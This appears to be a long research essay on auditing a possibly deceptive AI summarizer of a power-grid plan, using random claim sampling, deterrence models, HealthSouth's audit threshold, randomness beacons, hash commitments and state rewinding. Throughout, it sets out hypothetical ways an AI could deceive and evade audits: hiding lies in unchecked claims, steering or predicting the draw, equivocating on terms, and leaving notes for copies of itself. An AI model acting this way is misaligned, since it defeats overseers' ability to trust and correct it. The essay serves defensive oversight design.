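Here c is the auditor's reward for a catch, a is what it loses by running an audit, and f is what it loses by raising a false alarm. Ω is the solver's benefit from misbehaving, and D is the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward when caught. Doubling D halves the audit rate and leaves the honesty rate unchanged. A larger penalty makes lying less attractive, so the auditor gains less from auditing and audits less often, until lying is as tempting as before.

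An auditor who commits to fixed probabilities avoids this problem. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side complies when the inspector announces the procedure first. The auditor has to keep this commitment through long periods in which the audits find nothing, which is when a manager would be most tempted to cut them. Agarwal and colleagues instead keep adjusting the rewards during training. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced confident wrong answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. This is encouraging evidence that penalties in training can change behaviour, but it comes from ordinary coding errors, not from a system that saves one lie for an important plan.

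Penalties can also do harm. Blocki and colleagues include a cost of punishment in their model because heavy fines can create a fearful workplace. An AI system may instead become evasive. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor, it ended up declining to answer almost everything. A summarizer under heavy penalties might similarly make only claims too vague to be called false. Training can penalise only the lies that auditors catch, so it may also favour lies they tend to miss.

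Developers could instead threaten to retire any summarizer that lies. Retiring it protects people from its future lies, but the threat deters it only if something about its training makes it act to preserve its future use. The threat also fails if one successful lie lets the system escape any later penalty, which might happen if the approved grid plan gives the same AI system control over the network's monitoring. G then includes everything the system could do afterward, and there may be no L nine times as large.

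### Many small plans or one irreversible plan

A 10% detection probability is much more useful when checks are repeated over many plans. If a summarizer puts one lie in every plan, the chance that it escapes detection in t plans is 0.9^t, which falls below 5% at 29 plans. The first catch comes at the tenth plan on average, after nine lies have succeeded. If checking a false claim exposes it only 70% of the time, the chance of detection per plan drops to 7%, and it takes 42 plans to reach a 95% chance of a catch.

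These numbers assume that the summarizer keeps lying. If it lies in only one of the 29 plans, the auditor still has just a 10% chance of catching it. Repeated audits do better when the same fault stays in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an organisation with 20 controls on its handling of data. An auditor inspects eight of them each year and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The auditor gets three chances because the control stays deficient, whereas people may carry out an approved plan long before the next audit.

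A team that can audit only some of its plans also has to avoid running out of audits. In von Stengel's model, if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain but can violate them freely once they are gone. Suppose a team has one audit for ten plans and the penalty for a caught lie equals the gain from a successful one. The team's best schedule is to audit each of the first nine plans with probability 1/11 and the last with probability 2/11. It makes sense to hold the audit back a little because it deters lying only while it is unused.

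Catching a lie late may not undo the earlier ones. If the same ten plans each contain a lie and getting caught only ends the series, an average of 4.5 lies succeed before the single audit finds one. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the lies can do. Some AI safety researchers call a situation low-stakes if people care about a system's average behaviour over a long period and very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then catch a lie, retrain the summarizer and accept the damage so far. Random checks with a low detection probability may be adequate for routine maintenance schedules.

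But small plans can add up. In von Stengel's model, later violations can be worth more than earlier ones, as when a series of thefts finally yields enough nuclear material for a bomb. A summarizer could similarly gain a little more control with each of ten harmless-looking plans. Much more would then be at stake in the last plan than a reader could tell from its summary.

Auditing or retraining after an irreversible plan has been carried out is too late, so it makes sense to weight whole plans as well as claims. Suppose a team has 30 plans of 200 claims each, only one of them irreversible, and enough time for 20 checks per plan, or 600 in total. It could check all 200 claims in the irreversible plan and divide the other 400 checks among the remaining 29. The probability of detecting a single lie would fall from 10% to about 7% in those 29 plans, but in the irreversible plan it would rise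 from 10% to the probability that a check recognizes a lie. This is a very good trade if the team can identify the irreversible plan without relying on the summarizer's description.

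## Keeping the selection unpredictable

The power-grid auditor has a 10% chance of catching the lie only if the summarizer cannot tell which claims the auditor will check. What matters is everything the summarizer knows about the draw when it decides where to lie. Call this K. It might include records of past audits, the auditor's written policy or the date an engineer goes on holiday. A summarizer with one lie to place will put it in the claim that the auditor is least likely to draw, given K, so the guarantee against a single lie is

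the minimum, over all claims i, of Pr(auditor draws claim i | K)

An unreliable check multiplies this by the check sensitivity, as before.

Suppose the summarizer learns only that nobody will check claim 137, because the one person who could check it is away. The auditor still makes 20 random checks among the other 199 claims, so each of those has a 10.05% chance of being checked, and the auditor still reports a sampling rate of 10%. But the summarizer puts its lie in claim 137, where the auditor has no chance of catching it.

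If the summarizer knows nothing about which 20 of the 200 claims the auditor will check, it can only assign each claim a 10% chance of being checked. Secrecy preserves that chance but cannot raise it. The auditor checks exactly 20 claims, so the 200 probabilities add up to 20 whatever the summarizer knows, and the claim least likely to be checked has at most a 10% chance. Anything the summarizer learns that makes some claims more likely to be checked makes others less likely.

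A simple sampling pattern is enough to give a single lie a 10% chance of being checked. The auditor could roll a ten-sided die and check every tenth claim from that number on. Each claim is in exactly one of the ten possible samples, so each has a 10% chance of being checked. But a summarizer that learns one claim in the sample can work out the other 19. An ordinary random draw has about 1.6 × 10^27 possible samples, and even if the summarizer learns one claim in the sample, every other claim still has a 9.5% chance of being checked.

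### HealthSouth and the $5,000 threshold

Many auditors save time by ignoring everything below a fixed size. The rule is easy to defend, but anyone who knows it can hide a false entry below the cutoff.

HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation clinics and surgery centres, is one example. *HealthSouth Report Finds $2.7B in Fraudulent Accounting Entries* (Aguilar, 2004) reports that the company's own review committee concluded the fraud involved more than $2.7 billion in false or unsupported entries and stayed hidden for nearly seven years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2003 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleges that HealthSouth knew its outside auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain dollar amount, and that it kept its invented additions below that amount. It also alleges that the company varied the sums from one facility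 to the next because equal increases everywhere would have looked suspicious.

The $5,000 figure comes from an October 2003 congressional hearing, published in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 1* (2004); the SEC did not name the amount. Representative Greg Walden asked Michael Vines, a former employee in the fixed-assets department, whether it was accurate that the audit firm Ernst & Young did not look at anything below $5,000, and Vines said it was. He also testified that his supervisor had told him to move expenses between $500 and just under $5,000 into capital accounts, which makes a company look more profitable because it can spread the cost over several years.

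At a second hearing, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 2* (2004), Ernst & Young partner James Lamphron said the firm did not know whether the entries Vines described were connected to the larger fraud. He added that William Owens, a HealthSouth executive who had pleaded guilty, had indicated that they were not. The SEC's allegation concerns invented assets and Vines's testimony concerns reclassified expenses, so they may describe different entries. There is therefore better evidence that HealthSouth staff exploited some threshold than there is for the exact figure.

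Vines also agreed with Walden that the reclassified expenses came to more than a billion dollars. If so, there must have been over 200,000 of them, and random checks easily catch fraud that widespread. If even one in a hundred of the entries below $5,000 had been false, 300 random checks among them would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with no chance under the known threshold.

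The equalised rule never checks the least important claims. This is safe against a single lie if the auditor has rated the stakes correctly, but not against thousands of small lies that add up.

In 2002, after leaving HealthSouth, Vines wrote to Ernst & Young with an allegation about three accounts. The firm told HealthSouth's management about the allegation, gave it a few days to investigate, and then asked it for lists of the reclassified items in those accounts for two months of 2001. Some of the lists contained nothing from the business unit Vines had been mainly responsible for. Committee staff said that the firm had sampled no items below $5,000 from that unit. Wayne Dunn, a senior manager at the firm, replied that Vines's email had not mentioned any amounts. An auditor who samples from a list supplied by the party under audit cannot draw an item that the list omits, whatever the reason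 for the omission.

The firm also used size to choose which cash accounts to check. Lamphron testified that HealthSouth had over 2,600 cash accounts, and that the auditors asked banks to confirm about 50 of them, picking those with the largest balances and the most activity. He considered this well within industry standards. This is a reasonable way to cover a lot of money with few letters, but someone who knows the rule also knows that a small account with little activity won't be checked. A random draw of 50 would have given every account about a 1.9% chance of being checked.

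HealthSouth's internal auditors were even more predictable. Teresa Sanders, who ran the department until 1999, told the committee that she reported at large Monday meetings which facilities her team would visit in the coming week, so every other facility could expect no visit that week. Her team also had no access to the corporate books, so it could not check them for false entries.

### Habits, haphazard choices and reused seeds

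A summarizer that can see records of past audits can work out which claims are safe to lie about, even without a written policy. Suppose the last 30 claims in every power-grid summary are about purchasing, and the auditor skips them because they're dull. A random draw of 20 claims would miss all 30 only about 3% of the time, and twice in a row only about one time in a thousand. So after two audits without a purchasing check, the summarizer has good evidence that the auditor avoids purchasing. Auditors who deliberately avoid whatever they checked last time also create a predictable pattern, even though doing so may feel fairer or more random to them.

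Financial auditors sometimes pick items "haphazardly", following no method but trying not to favour anything. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Increasing Sample Size to Mitigate the Influence of Population Characteristics in Haphazard Sampling*. They found that the appearance and position of items influenced which ones people picked, and that larger samples did not remove the bias. The participants were not facing an opponent who had studied their habits. Such an opponent could exploit even a mild bias. If the auditor is half as likely to pick the first claim on the list as an average one, the guarantee falls from 10% to 5%.

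The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) requires auditors of American listed companies to include "an element of unpredictability" in their choice of procedures. Its *Fraud Risk Resources* gives the examples of testing items outside the usual selection parameters and performing procedures unannounced. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's fraud standard, suggests counting cash by surprise and observing inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations. It also suggests counting inventory at all locations on the same date, so that there is no unchecked location for the company to predict.

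These measures would have made a $5,000 threshold riskier to exploit. But the requirement sets no minimum chance that any particular item will be checked, and an "element" of unpredictability can be very small. Suppose the grid auditor habitually checks the same 19 claims and adds one drawn at random from the other 181. A summarizer that knows this habit can put a single lie among the 181, where the 19 habitual checks will miss it and the random check has only a 1/181 chance, or about 0.6%, of catching it.

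A sample drawn by a computer can also be predictable. The program usually starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sample. If an auditor checks 20 claims from every 200-claim summary and always leaves the seed at 42, the program picks the same 20 positions each time, so a summarizer that has seen one audit can predict which positions the next one will check.

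The summarizer may be able to influence which claims are checked. If the auditor asks it for 20 random numbers, for instance, it can leave out the number of the claim that contains the lie. Asking another copy of the same model is not much better, since the summarizer might be able to guess which numbers the copy will choose. Less obviously, the summarizer can keep a claim out of the sample after the draw if it reports that the evidence for claim 137, say, isn't available yet and the auditor checks another claim instead. The simplest defence is to count missing evidence as a failed check.

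### Rolling dice

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to roll dice in private after receiving the summary. Three ten-sided dice of different colours give a number from 000 to 999. The auditor divides it by 200 and takes the remainder, with 0 standing for claim 200. Each claim corresponds to five of the thousand possible rolls. The auditor rolls again whenever a claim repeats, and needs about 21 rolls on average to get 20 different claims.

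The number of claims has to divide evenly into the number of possible rolls, or some claims will be more likely to be picked than others. If the summary has 211 claims, the same method gives four rolls to each of claims 156 to 210 and five to each of the others. The summarizer would put its lie in one of the 55 claims with four rolls. To avoid this, the auditor should ignore any roll of 844 or above, since 844 is four times 211.

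The auditor can roll dice in private if everyone trusts them. But an auditor who dislikes a result can roll again without leaving a trace, and one under pressure to approve the plan might do so. Election officials have a similar problem, because the losing side has to believe that nobody steered the audit away from the suspicious precincts. *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (Cordero, Wagner and Dill, 2006) recommends rolling ten-sided dice in public. Onlookers can inspect the dice and write down the results themselves, whereas very few people can tell whether a computer's random-number generator is rigged.

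For the grid plan, the auditor would first give the witnesses the numbered list and the rule for turning dice rolls into claims, then roll in front of them. They should agree on the rule beforehand because someone who can choose it after seeing the dice can choose the sample.

### Published seeds and randomness beacons

Rolling dice is tedious for large samples, and witnesses have to be present or trust a video. A published program can instead pick the sample, using the outcome of a public random event as its seed. RFC 3797 (Eastlake, 2004) describes such a procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and picks volunteers at random for the committee that nominates its leaders.

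To apply this method to the grid plan, the auditor publishes the numbered list of claims, the program and the name of a future event, such as next Saturday's national lottery. After the draw, the program combines the winning numbers with a counter and puts them through a hash function, which turns any text into a large number that looks random. It divides this number by 200 and uses the remainder to pick the first claim. It then removes that claim from the list, increases the counter by one, hashes again and divides by 199. It continues this way until it has picked 20 claims. Anyone with the lottery results can run the program and get the same sample.

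The event that supplies the seed needs enough possible outcomes. Two ten-sided dice allow only 100 possible samples, and the summarizer can work out all of them in advance. Each claim appears in ten of these samples on average, but by chance some claims appear in far fewer. The least-checked of the 200 claims would probably appear in only about three, so the guaranteed minimum chance of being checked drops from 10% to around 3%. With six dice and a million possible seeds, the least-checked claim would still have about a 9.9% chance of being checked.

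A randomness beacon can serve the same purpose as a lottery, with more frequent results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a beacon that publishes a new 512-bit random value every minute, with a timestamp and a digital signature. Users have to trust NIST not to look at a value early or tamper with it. The League of Entropy reduces this problem by having a group of organisations generate each value jointly, so that a few dishonest members cannot predict or choose it.

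The auditor must name the exact minute in advance. Otherwise, a dishonest auditor who knows where the lie is can wait for a value whose sample misses it. If a single draw has a 90% chance of missing the lie, a choice of two values raises the chance that at least one sample misses it to 99%.

### Private or public randomness

Private and public draws both give a 10% chance of a check if the summarizer cannot predict the draw. They differ in who else must be trusted and in when the summarizer learns the result.

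A private draw can stay secret until the auditor opens the page being checked, so the summarizer has little time to prepare for that particular check. But the people approving the plan have to trust the auditor that the draw was random. This seems acceptable for a small team checking its own AI system, but less so if the auditor works for the company that wants the plan approved, or is itself an AI that might cooperate with the summarizer.

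A public draw lets outsiders confirm that the auditor checked the claims that were selected. But the summarizer learns the sample at the same time as everyone else, which is dangerous if it can still change the summary or the evidence.

Combining private digits with digits from a public beacon gives most of the benefits of both. The auditor rolls a long string of digits in private and leaves them in a sealed envelope with a third party. A beacon later publishes a string of the same length. The auditor adds the two strings digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum, and uses the result as the seed. If either string is random and independent of the other, the seed is random too, so neither a dishonest auditor nor a dishonest beacon can control the sample alone. The summarizer cannot work out the sample while the envelope is sealed, and anyone can verify it once the checks are over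 and the third party opens the envelope. The auditor must seal the private digits before the beacon publishes, since an auditor who already knew the beacon's string could choose digits to produce any seed.

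## Fixing the summary before the draw

If the summarizer can still edit the power-grid summary after a public draw, the 10% chance of catching its lie disappears. If the draw includes the false claim, the summarizer replaces it with a true one, so the auditor always finds 20 true claims. By then, the people approving the plan have probably read the version with the lie.

The summarizer may not need to edit the claim. It could write a new test report to support it, or exploit a vague word. Suppose claim 12 is "the old control system stays available for thirty days" and claim 140 is "operators can switch back to any available system within an hour", but the old system will sit disconnected in a storeroom. The summarizer can tell an auditor who asks about claim 12 that "available" means on site, and one who asks about claim 140 that it means connected and running. Each claim is true in the sense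 given, but a reader who puts them together will wrongly conclude that operators can switch back to the old system at any time during the thirty days. Even an auditor who checked all 200 claims might pass both. If the summarizer had to define the word before the draw, one of the two claims would be false, and 20 checks would have a 10% chance of including it.

The remedy is a commitment, a record that fixes the plan, the claims and their evidence so that any change after the draw would be noticed.

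### What the record has to contain

The record must include the whole plan, because the auditor will compare the claims with it. It must also list the claims in numbered order, because the draw picks numbers, and someone who could renumber the list afterward could move a lie out of the sample. A glossary should fix the meaning of any ambiguous word.

The record should also include the evidence for each claim. This protection is limited, because a summarizer with one lie can forge one test report in advance. But if it could wait for the draw, it would need the forgery only 10% of the time, and could tailor it to the auditor's questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) requires the evidence to be fixed in advance for audits of private software. The owner hashes and signs the files beforehand, and the audit stops with an error if a file no longer matches. For the grid plan, the rule needs to exclude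 only late evidence from the summarizer. The auditor should still be free to gather new evidence, for example by testing a relay.

The record should also include the audit's rules, so that nobody can argue after an unlucky draw that claim 137 was out of scope. In *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026), a company whose AI system searches its clients' documents must publish a commitment to its privacy limits and the audit period before that period begins, so that it cannot renegotiate them later.

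For a small team, keeping a copy of all this in a folder the summarizer cannot write to may be enough. Cryptography becomes useful when the plan is confidential, or when outsiders need assurance that the auditor didn't help someone swap a page.

### Hashes, salts and hash trees

The hash functions that auditors use to turn lottery numbers into a sample can also fix the contents of a document. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) compares a hash to a human fingerprint. It is short and identifies the file, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. With a good modern hash function, changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who publishes a file's hash therefore cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

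Short claims need one more precaution. An outsider who suspects that a secret claim reads "the old control system stays connected for thirty days" can hash that sentence, try other numbers of days, and see which result matches. To prevent this, whoever makes the commitment adds a long random string, called a salt, to the claim before hashing it. They later open the commitment by revealing the claim and the salt, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs: hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, which means nobody can feasibly open it to two different contents.

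A salted hash can also replace the sealed envelope that holds the auditor's private digits. The auditor publishes the hash before the beacon produces its string, and reveals the digits afterward. An auditor who dislikes the combined result could still refuse to reveal the digits, so a refusal has to count as a failed audit.

A hash tree reduces many hashes to one. For the grid summary, a program hashes each of the 200 claims, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains after eight rounds. Changing any claim changes the root. To open claim 137, its author reveals the claim, the salt and at most eight other hashes. A checker can then recalculate the root without seeing the other 199 claims. Opening one claim in a list of a million would take about 20 other hashes. *MemMark* (2026) uses a signed root for the stored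 memories of AI agents, so that someone can check one surviving record even if others are missing.

### The steps in order

The NoCherry protocol combines these pieces. Karamuk and colleagues designed it to keep owners of private datasets, such as secret test questions for AI models, from cherry-picking the items they show to auditors. If it were adapted to the power-grid summary, the submitter would be the developer, or the summarizer itself if it has enough access.

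1. The submitter puts each claim in a file with its evidence, and calculates a salted hash of each file. It also hashes the plan and the glossary.
2. It signs the list of hashes, along with the number of claims, the sampling rate and the number of the current beacon round.
3. It sends the signed list to several independent servers. Each server records when the list arrived, and rejects it if the random value that will pick the sample is already out or about to appear.
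4. The beacon publishes that value two rounds after the round named in the list. A program combines it with the hash of the signed list and picks 20 claims.
5. The submitter opens those 20 claims by revealing their files and salts.
6. Anyone can now check the signatures and arrival times, repeat the selection, and compare each file with its hash. The auditor then checks the claims themselves.

The signature in the second step proves who sent the list, so the sender can't later deny sending it. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) explains this for a similar procedure.

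A selected claim that the submitter doesn't open counts as false, as with any missing evidence. Otherwise, the submitter could commit to the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet and write the file only if it isn't selected. The rule also penalizes an honest developer whose disk fails, so it would make sense to leave an encrypted copy of everything with a third party. NoCherry also lets the submitter reveal extra items, but labels them separately so that a few well-supported claims can't be mistaken for part of the random sample.

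The beacon in NoCherry produces a value every three seconds, so the round number in the second step is important. Without it, each server would use the next value after the list arrived, and a small network delay could lead two servers to pick different samples. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers and artificial delays of up to three seconds. The servers split between two rounds in 211 of 420 trials, and nearly all of those splits produced different samples, which could let a submitter choose between them. With the round number fixed, the servers that accepted a list always agreed, but they rejected lists that arrived too late. Changes to a power grid don't need approval within seconds, so a beacon value from an hour later would probably be a better choice.

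Committing to the summary takes negligible time and storage. A laptop committed to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds, and the list needed about 67 bytes per item. At that rate, the list for the grid summary would take up about 13 kilobytes, which is too small to justify a hash tree.

Some AI services could follow the same order continuously. *IMMACULATE* (2026) is a method for checking that a company runs the AI model it advertises. The company's server sends every answer with a commitment to some of the calculations behind it. The auditor reveals which requests were tests and asks for proof only after receiving these commitments. The server has to commit honestly to every answer because any of them might be a test.

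### Who must be honest

NoCherry's guarantee depends on secure hashes and signatures. It also assumes that the beacon's operators don't collude in large enough numbers to predict or control its values, and that at least one of the servers the auditor relies on records arrival times honestly.

The assumption about the servers seems the weakest. If all of them cooperate with the submitter, they can accept a list written after the draw and record an earlier arrival time. The signed round number doesn't prevent this, since the beacon's schedule is public and anyone can write down an old number. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that they assume something close to what they want to prove. The practical answer is to choose operators with different interests. For the grid plan, these might be the regulator, a consumer group and a neighbouring utility.

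The evidence for the protocol is still limited. Karamuk and colleagues sketch their security arguments but don't give full proofs, and they ran their tests on local servers. They have not yet used the current version in production.

### Repeating the draw until it misses the lie

Even if the beacon and servers are honest, the submitter can cheat by preparing several commitments to the same summary, each with different salts or the claims in a different order. The selection depends on the hash of the signed list, so each version gets its own random sample. The submitter registers them all, waits for the beacon, and shows the auditor only a version whose sample misses the lie.

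If one draw includes a false claim with probability P, then g independent draws all include one with probability P^g. A submitter who secretly makes g draws therefore escapes with probability 1 − P^g. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of a 10% sample from 1,000 items, ten of them bad. The probability of escape is 0.35 with one honest draw and 0.88 with five hidden draws.

For one lie in the 200-claim summary, the chance that every draw includes the lie falls as follows.

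| Claims checked | One draw | Two draws | Five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 190 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 20 checks, the first draw misses the lie 90% of the time, so the submitter rarely needs a second. Repeated draws weaken an otherwise strong audit more. An auditor who checks half the claims expects to include the lie half the time, but five hidden draws reduce this to 3%. Repeated draws also undermine deterrence, because with 20 checks, five draws raise the penalty needed to make lying unprofitable on average from nine times the gain to 99,999 times.

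NoCherry allows only one commitment per name. A name consists of the public key that identifies the submitter's signature, a label such as "grid control plan", and a sequence number. The people relying on the audit choose the name and the servers in advance, and require a receipt from every server for the same commitment. An honest server registers only one commitment under a name, so as long as one server is honest, no second version can collect a full set of receipts.

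The submitter could still look at the draw, abandon the commitment and claim that a server had failed. The auditor therefore asks the servers directly which commitment they hold under the name. If any server has one signed by the submitter, the auditor must check that commitment, and the audit fails unless the submitter produces the selected claims and a full set of receipts. A real server failure can therefore also cause an honest submitter to fail the audit.

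The rule doesn't help an auditor who accepts any name, because a submitter can create new keys for free. Someone has to tie each key to an accountable organisation. Plans also change for good reasons, and each new version of the summary needs a new draw. But a developer might withdraw the grid plan for "a small correction" just after the draw selects the lie. A sensible auditor would finish checking the old version before accepting a new one, and keep the selected claims in the next sample.

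### Restoring the model to a saved state

If the summarizer is an AI model running on a machine that the auditor controls, the auditor can hold it to its answers without hashes. The auditor saves the model's state after it has written the summary, then asks it to support claim 12. Next, the auditor restores the saved state and asks about claim 137. Restoring the state erases the conversation about claim 12, so the answer about claim 137 cannot depend on it.

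*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* shows why this can substitute for commitment. A model that remembers the auditor's earlier questions can adapt each new answer to them. If the auditor instead restores the same state before each question, that state already determines the model's answer to every possible question. In the proof systems the paper studies, a cheating model therefore does no better than one that committed to its answers in advance.

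For the grid summary, the auditor could ask a restored copy what "available" means without mentioning either claim, and then judge both claims by that definition. Asking about the word and claim 12 together would be a mistake, because the model could choose a definition that suits the claim. Restoring the state only makes its answer independent of other questions. If the model has a convincing false defence of claim 137, it will give the same defence after every restoration.

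Rewinding can take less work than hashing because the model doesn't have to prepare answers that nobody requests. In a test on an ordinary computation, the program producing the proof ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster with rewinding than with hash commitments. Part of the gain came from lower security settings, which were enough because a cheating program could no longer make unlimited hidden attempts. For a plan summary, the model would assemble evidence for only the 20 selected claims instead of all 200.

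Rewinding also avoids relying on cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* mentions recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would make elliptic-curve cryptography easier to attack. NoCherry uses elliptic curves for both its signatures and its beacon. The claimed attack may turn out to be wrong or impractical, but a protocol meant to restrain very capable AI systems has some reason not to depend on problems those systems might learn to solve.

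The guarantee fails if the model can keep any memory outside the saved state. A summarizer that can write to a shared file while answering about claim 12 can leave a note for the copy that answers about claim 137. It could also use a database, an email account or another running model. The auditor has to cut off or restore all of these, and the saved state must include the source of any random choices the model makes. This is much easier for a model that only answers questions than for one that needs tools to find its evidence.

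Restoring a large model also takes computing time, which the analysis leaves out, though this should matter little for 20 questions. A bigger drawback is that outsiders have to trust whoever controls the machine. An outside auditor who reaches the model only through the developer's website cannot tell whether the developer restored it. NoCherry, by contrast, leaves receipts that anyone can check years later.

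### The committed plan and the plan carried out

Committing to the summary before the draw also locks in any lie it contains. If everyone follows the protocol, the auditor gets 20 claims that nobody has altered since the draw, but the chance that the lie is among them is still 10%. Any fact that the summary leaves out also stays hidden.

Committing to a plan also doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one AI model and then uses another on its customers. The usual cryptographic remedy is for the company to commit to the audited model and prove that each answer came from it. No similar proof exists that a crew moving cables in a substation followed the committed plan.

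The link is easier to enforce for single computer actions. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects people who let an AI agent use their web browser. It shows the user the real recipient and amount of a payment, taken from the pending action rather than the AI's description, and checks them again just before the payment goes out. In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this protection, depending on the AI model, and never succeeded with it. The agents still completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. This is encouraging for payments, which a person can understand at a glance, but nobody can understand the grid plan that quickly, so it needs a summary.

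A similar comparison could still protect parts of the grid plan. A program can check each software command against the committed plan before running it, even if no person has read the whole plan. For physical work, someone on site would have to make the comparison. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agents, explains that checking before execution can stop a bad plan before it does irreversible harm, but requires the complete plan. The survey adds that checking during execution can handle changes but cannot cover actions the system has not yet generated, and that checking afterward is too late to prevent harm.

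Even if everyone is honest, a faithfully executed plan can also become unsafe because the world changes after the check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) finds the same kind of problem in AI agents that plan and act in several steps. The claim that the old control system can carry the full load might be true when the auditor checks it in April and false during a heat wave in July.

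Stopping the plan whenever anything changes would be too strict. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that is about to release a dataset after reading that it was approved. A routine update and a failed safety test both change the version number, so a rule based only on that number blocks the release in either case. A better rule checks whether the facts that made the release acceptable still hold. For the grid plan, this would mean rechecking the critical claims shortly before any irreversible step, including the claim about the old system's capacity before anyone disconnects the new system's backup.

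## What checking a single claim can miss

In one audit out of ten, the 20 checks on the power-grid summary include the false claim, and catching the lie then depends on that one check. Suppose the lie is claim 137, "the old control system can carry the full load", while an appendix to the plan gives the system's tested capacity as 92% of last summer's peak. The auditor has to isolate the claim, find the evidence, compare the two and reach a verdict. Most failures in these steps lower the check sensitivity, s, which reduces the chance of catching the lie in proportion. Others leave the lie off the list of claims, so no sample can include it.

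### From the drawn claim to the verdict

To isolate a claim, someone has to split the summary into statements that are true or false on their own. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used an AI model to split their system's answers about heart disease into claims that state one fact each. The model labelled each claim as either a general medical statement or a statement about a particular patient, then checked the general statements against the guidelines. It didn't check the statements about patients, because the guidelines don't cover individuals. That is reasonable for a medical experiment, but a similar exemption in the grid audit would let the summarizer avoid the check by phrasing its lie as an exempt statement.

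Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the part that is false. "The old system can carry the full load while crews replace the relays" might become one claim that the system can carry the full load and another that crews will replace the relays. Both could be true even if the system can't carry the full load during the replacement, because neither claim keeps the word "while". If the split drops a qualifier such as "in mild weather", a true statement can become false, and the auditor raises a false alarm.

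The next step is finding the evidence, and a poor search lowers s. The cardiology verifier saw only five guideline passages per claim. Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the passages. Together the four exposed 59 errors, but each missed 12 to 17 of them. Letting the summarizer choose the evidence is worse, because the summarizer can offer a test report from a mild week in April. Some readers never open the evidence. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a court filing whose citations to non-existent cases got past both the lawyer who filed it and the trial court that relied on it.

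A checker comparing a claim with its source can miss an error because the difference is small. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate". Of the 59 errors in the cardiology study, two thirds were wrong numbers or recommendations that were too strong or too weak, and only six cited a guideline for something it didn't contain. The difference between "92%" and "full" is similarly small, and the summarizer could pass it off as rounding.

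Finally, the auditor needs a rule for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The cardiology system accepted them. Under that rule, a lying summarizer would be safest telling lies that can't be tested. Counting unsettled claims as failures prevents this, but an honest summary will then fail more often.

### Two ways for a check to fail

A check can miss a lie even if the auditor does everything right, because the test may not expose it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates this from human error. An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Here the verifier is a person and the prover is an AI model. In each round, the person chooses a check, asks the model for the details and carries the check out. The person does this correctly with probability at least c, and a correct check passes a false claim with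 probability at most q. The person therefore catches a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q), and it survives the round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The paper's example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that one speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks one at random in each round. If one of J requirements fails, q is 1 − 1/J, so in this example q includes the chance that the random draw misses the failed requirement. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to hold the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. The same formula gives 665 checks for 200 requirements. About 600 would be needed even without human error, as under the rule of three.

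Extra checks also give an honest summary more chances to fail. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim has at least a c^m chance of surviving m rounds, which is only 12% for 20 rounds at c = 0.9. The real chance is probably much higher, because this lower bound counts every human mistake as a possible false alarm.

Once the auditor has drawn claim 137, q describes only the test, and s is at least c(1 − q). Suppose the auditor runs the old system for a day, and demand is high enough to expose the shortfall on half of all days. If the auditor reads the results correctly 90% of the time and otherwise misses the problem, s is 0.45, and 20 checks catch the lie 4.5% of the time. Having three engineers read the same results might raise c to nearly 1, but s would still be no more than 0.5 unless the auditor ran the test on more days.

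Nobody has measured c for people using this protocol. An average success rate wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee has to hold for any answer the model gives, including a truthful one presented confusingly. A summarizer that can identify the claims auditors find hardest to check will put its lie in one of them, so the relevant s is the lowest on the list.

### How often checkers find errors

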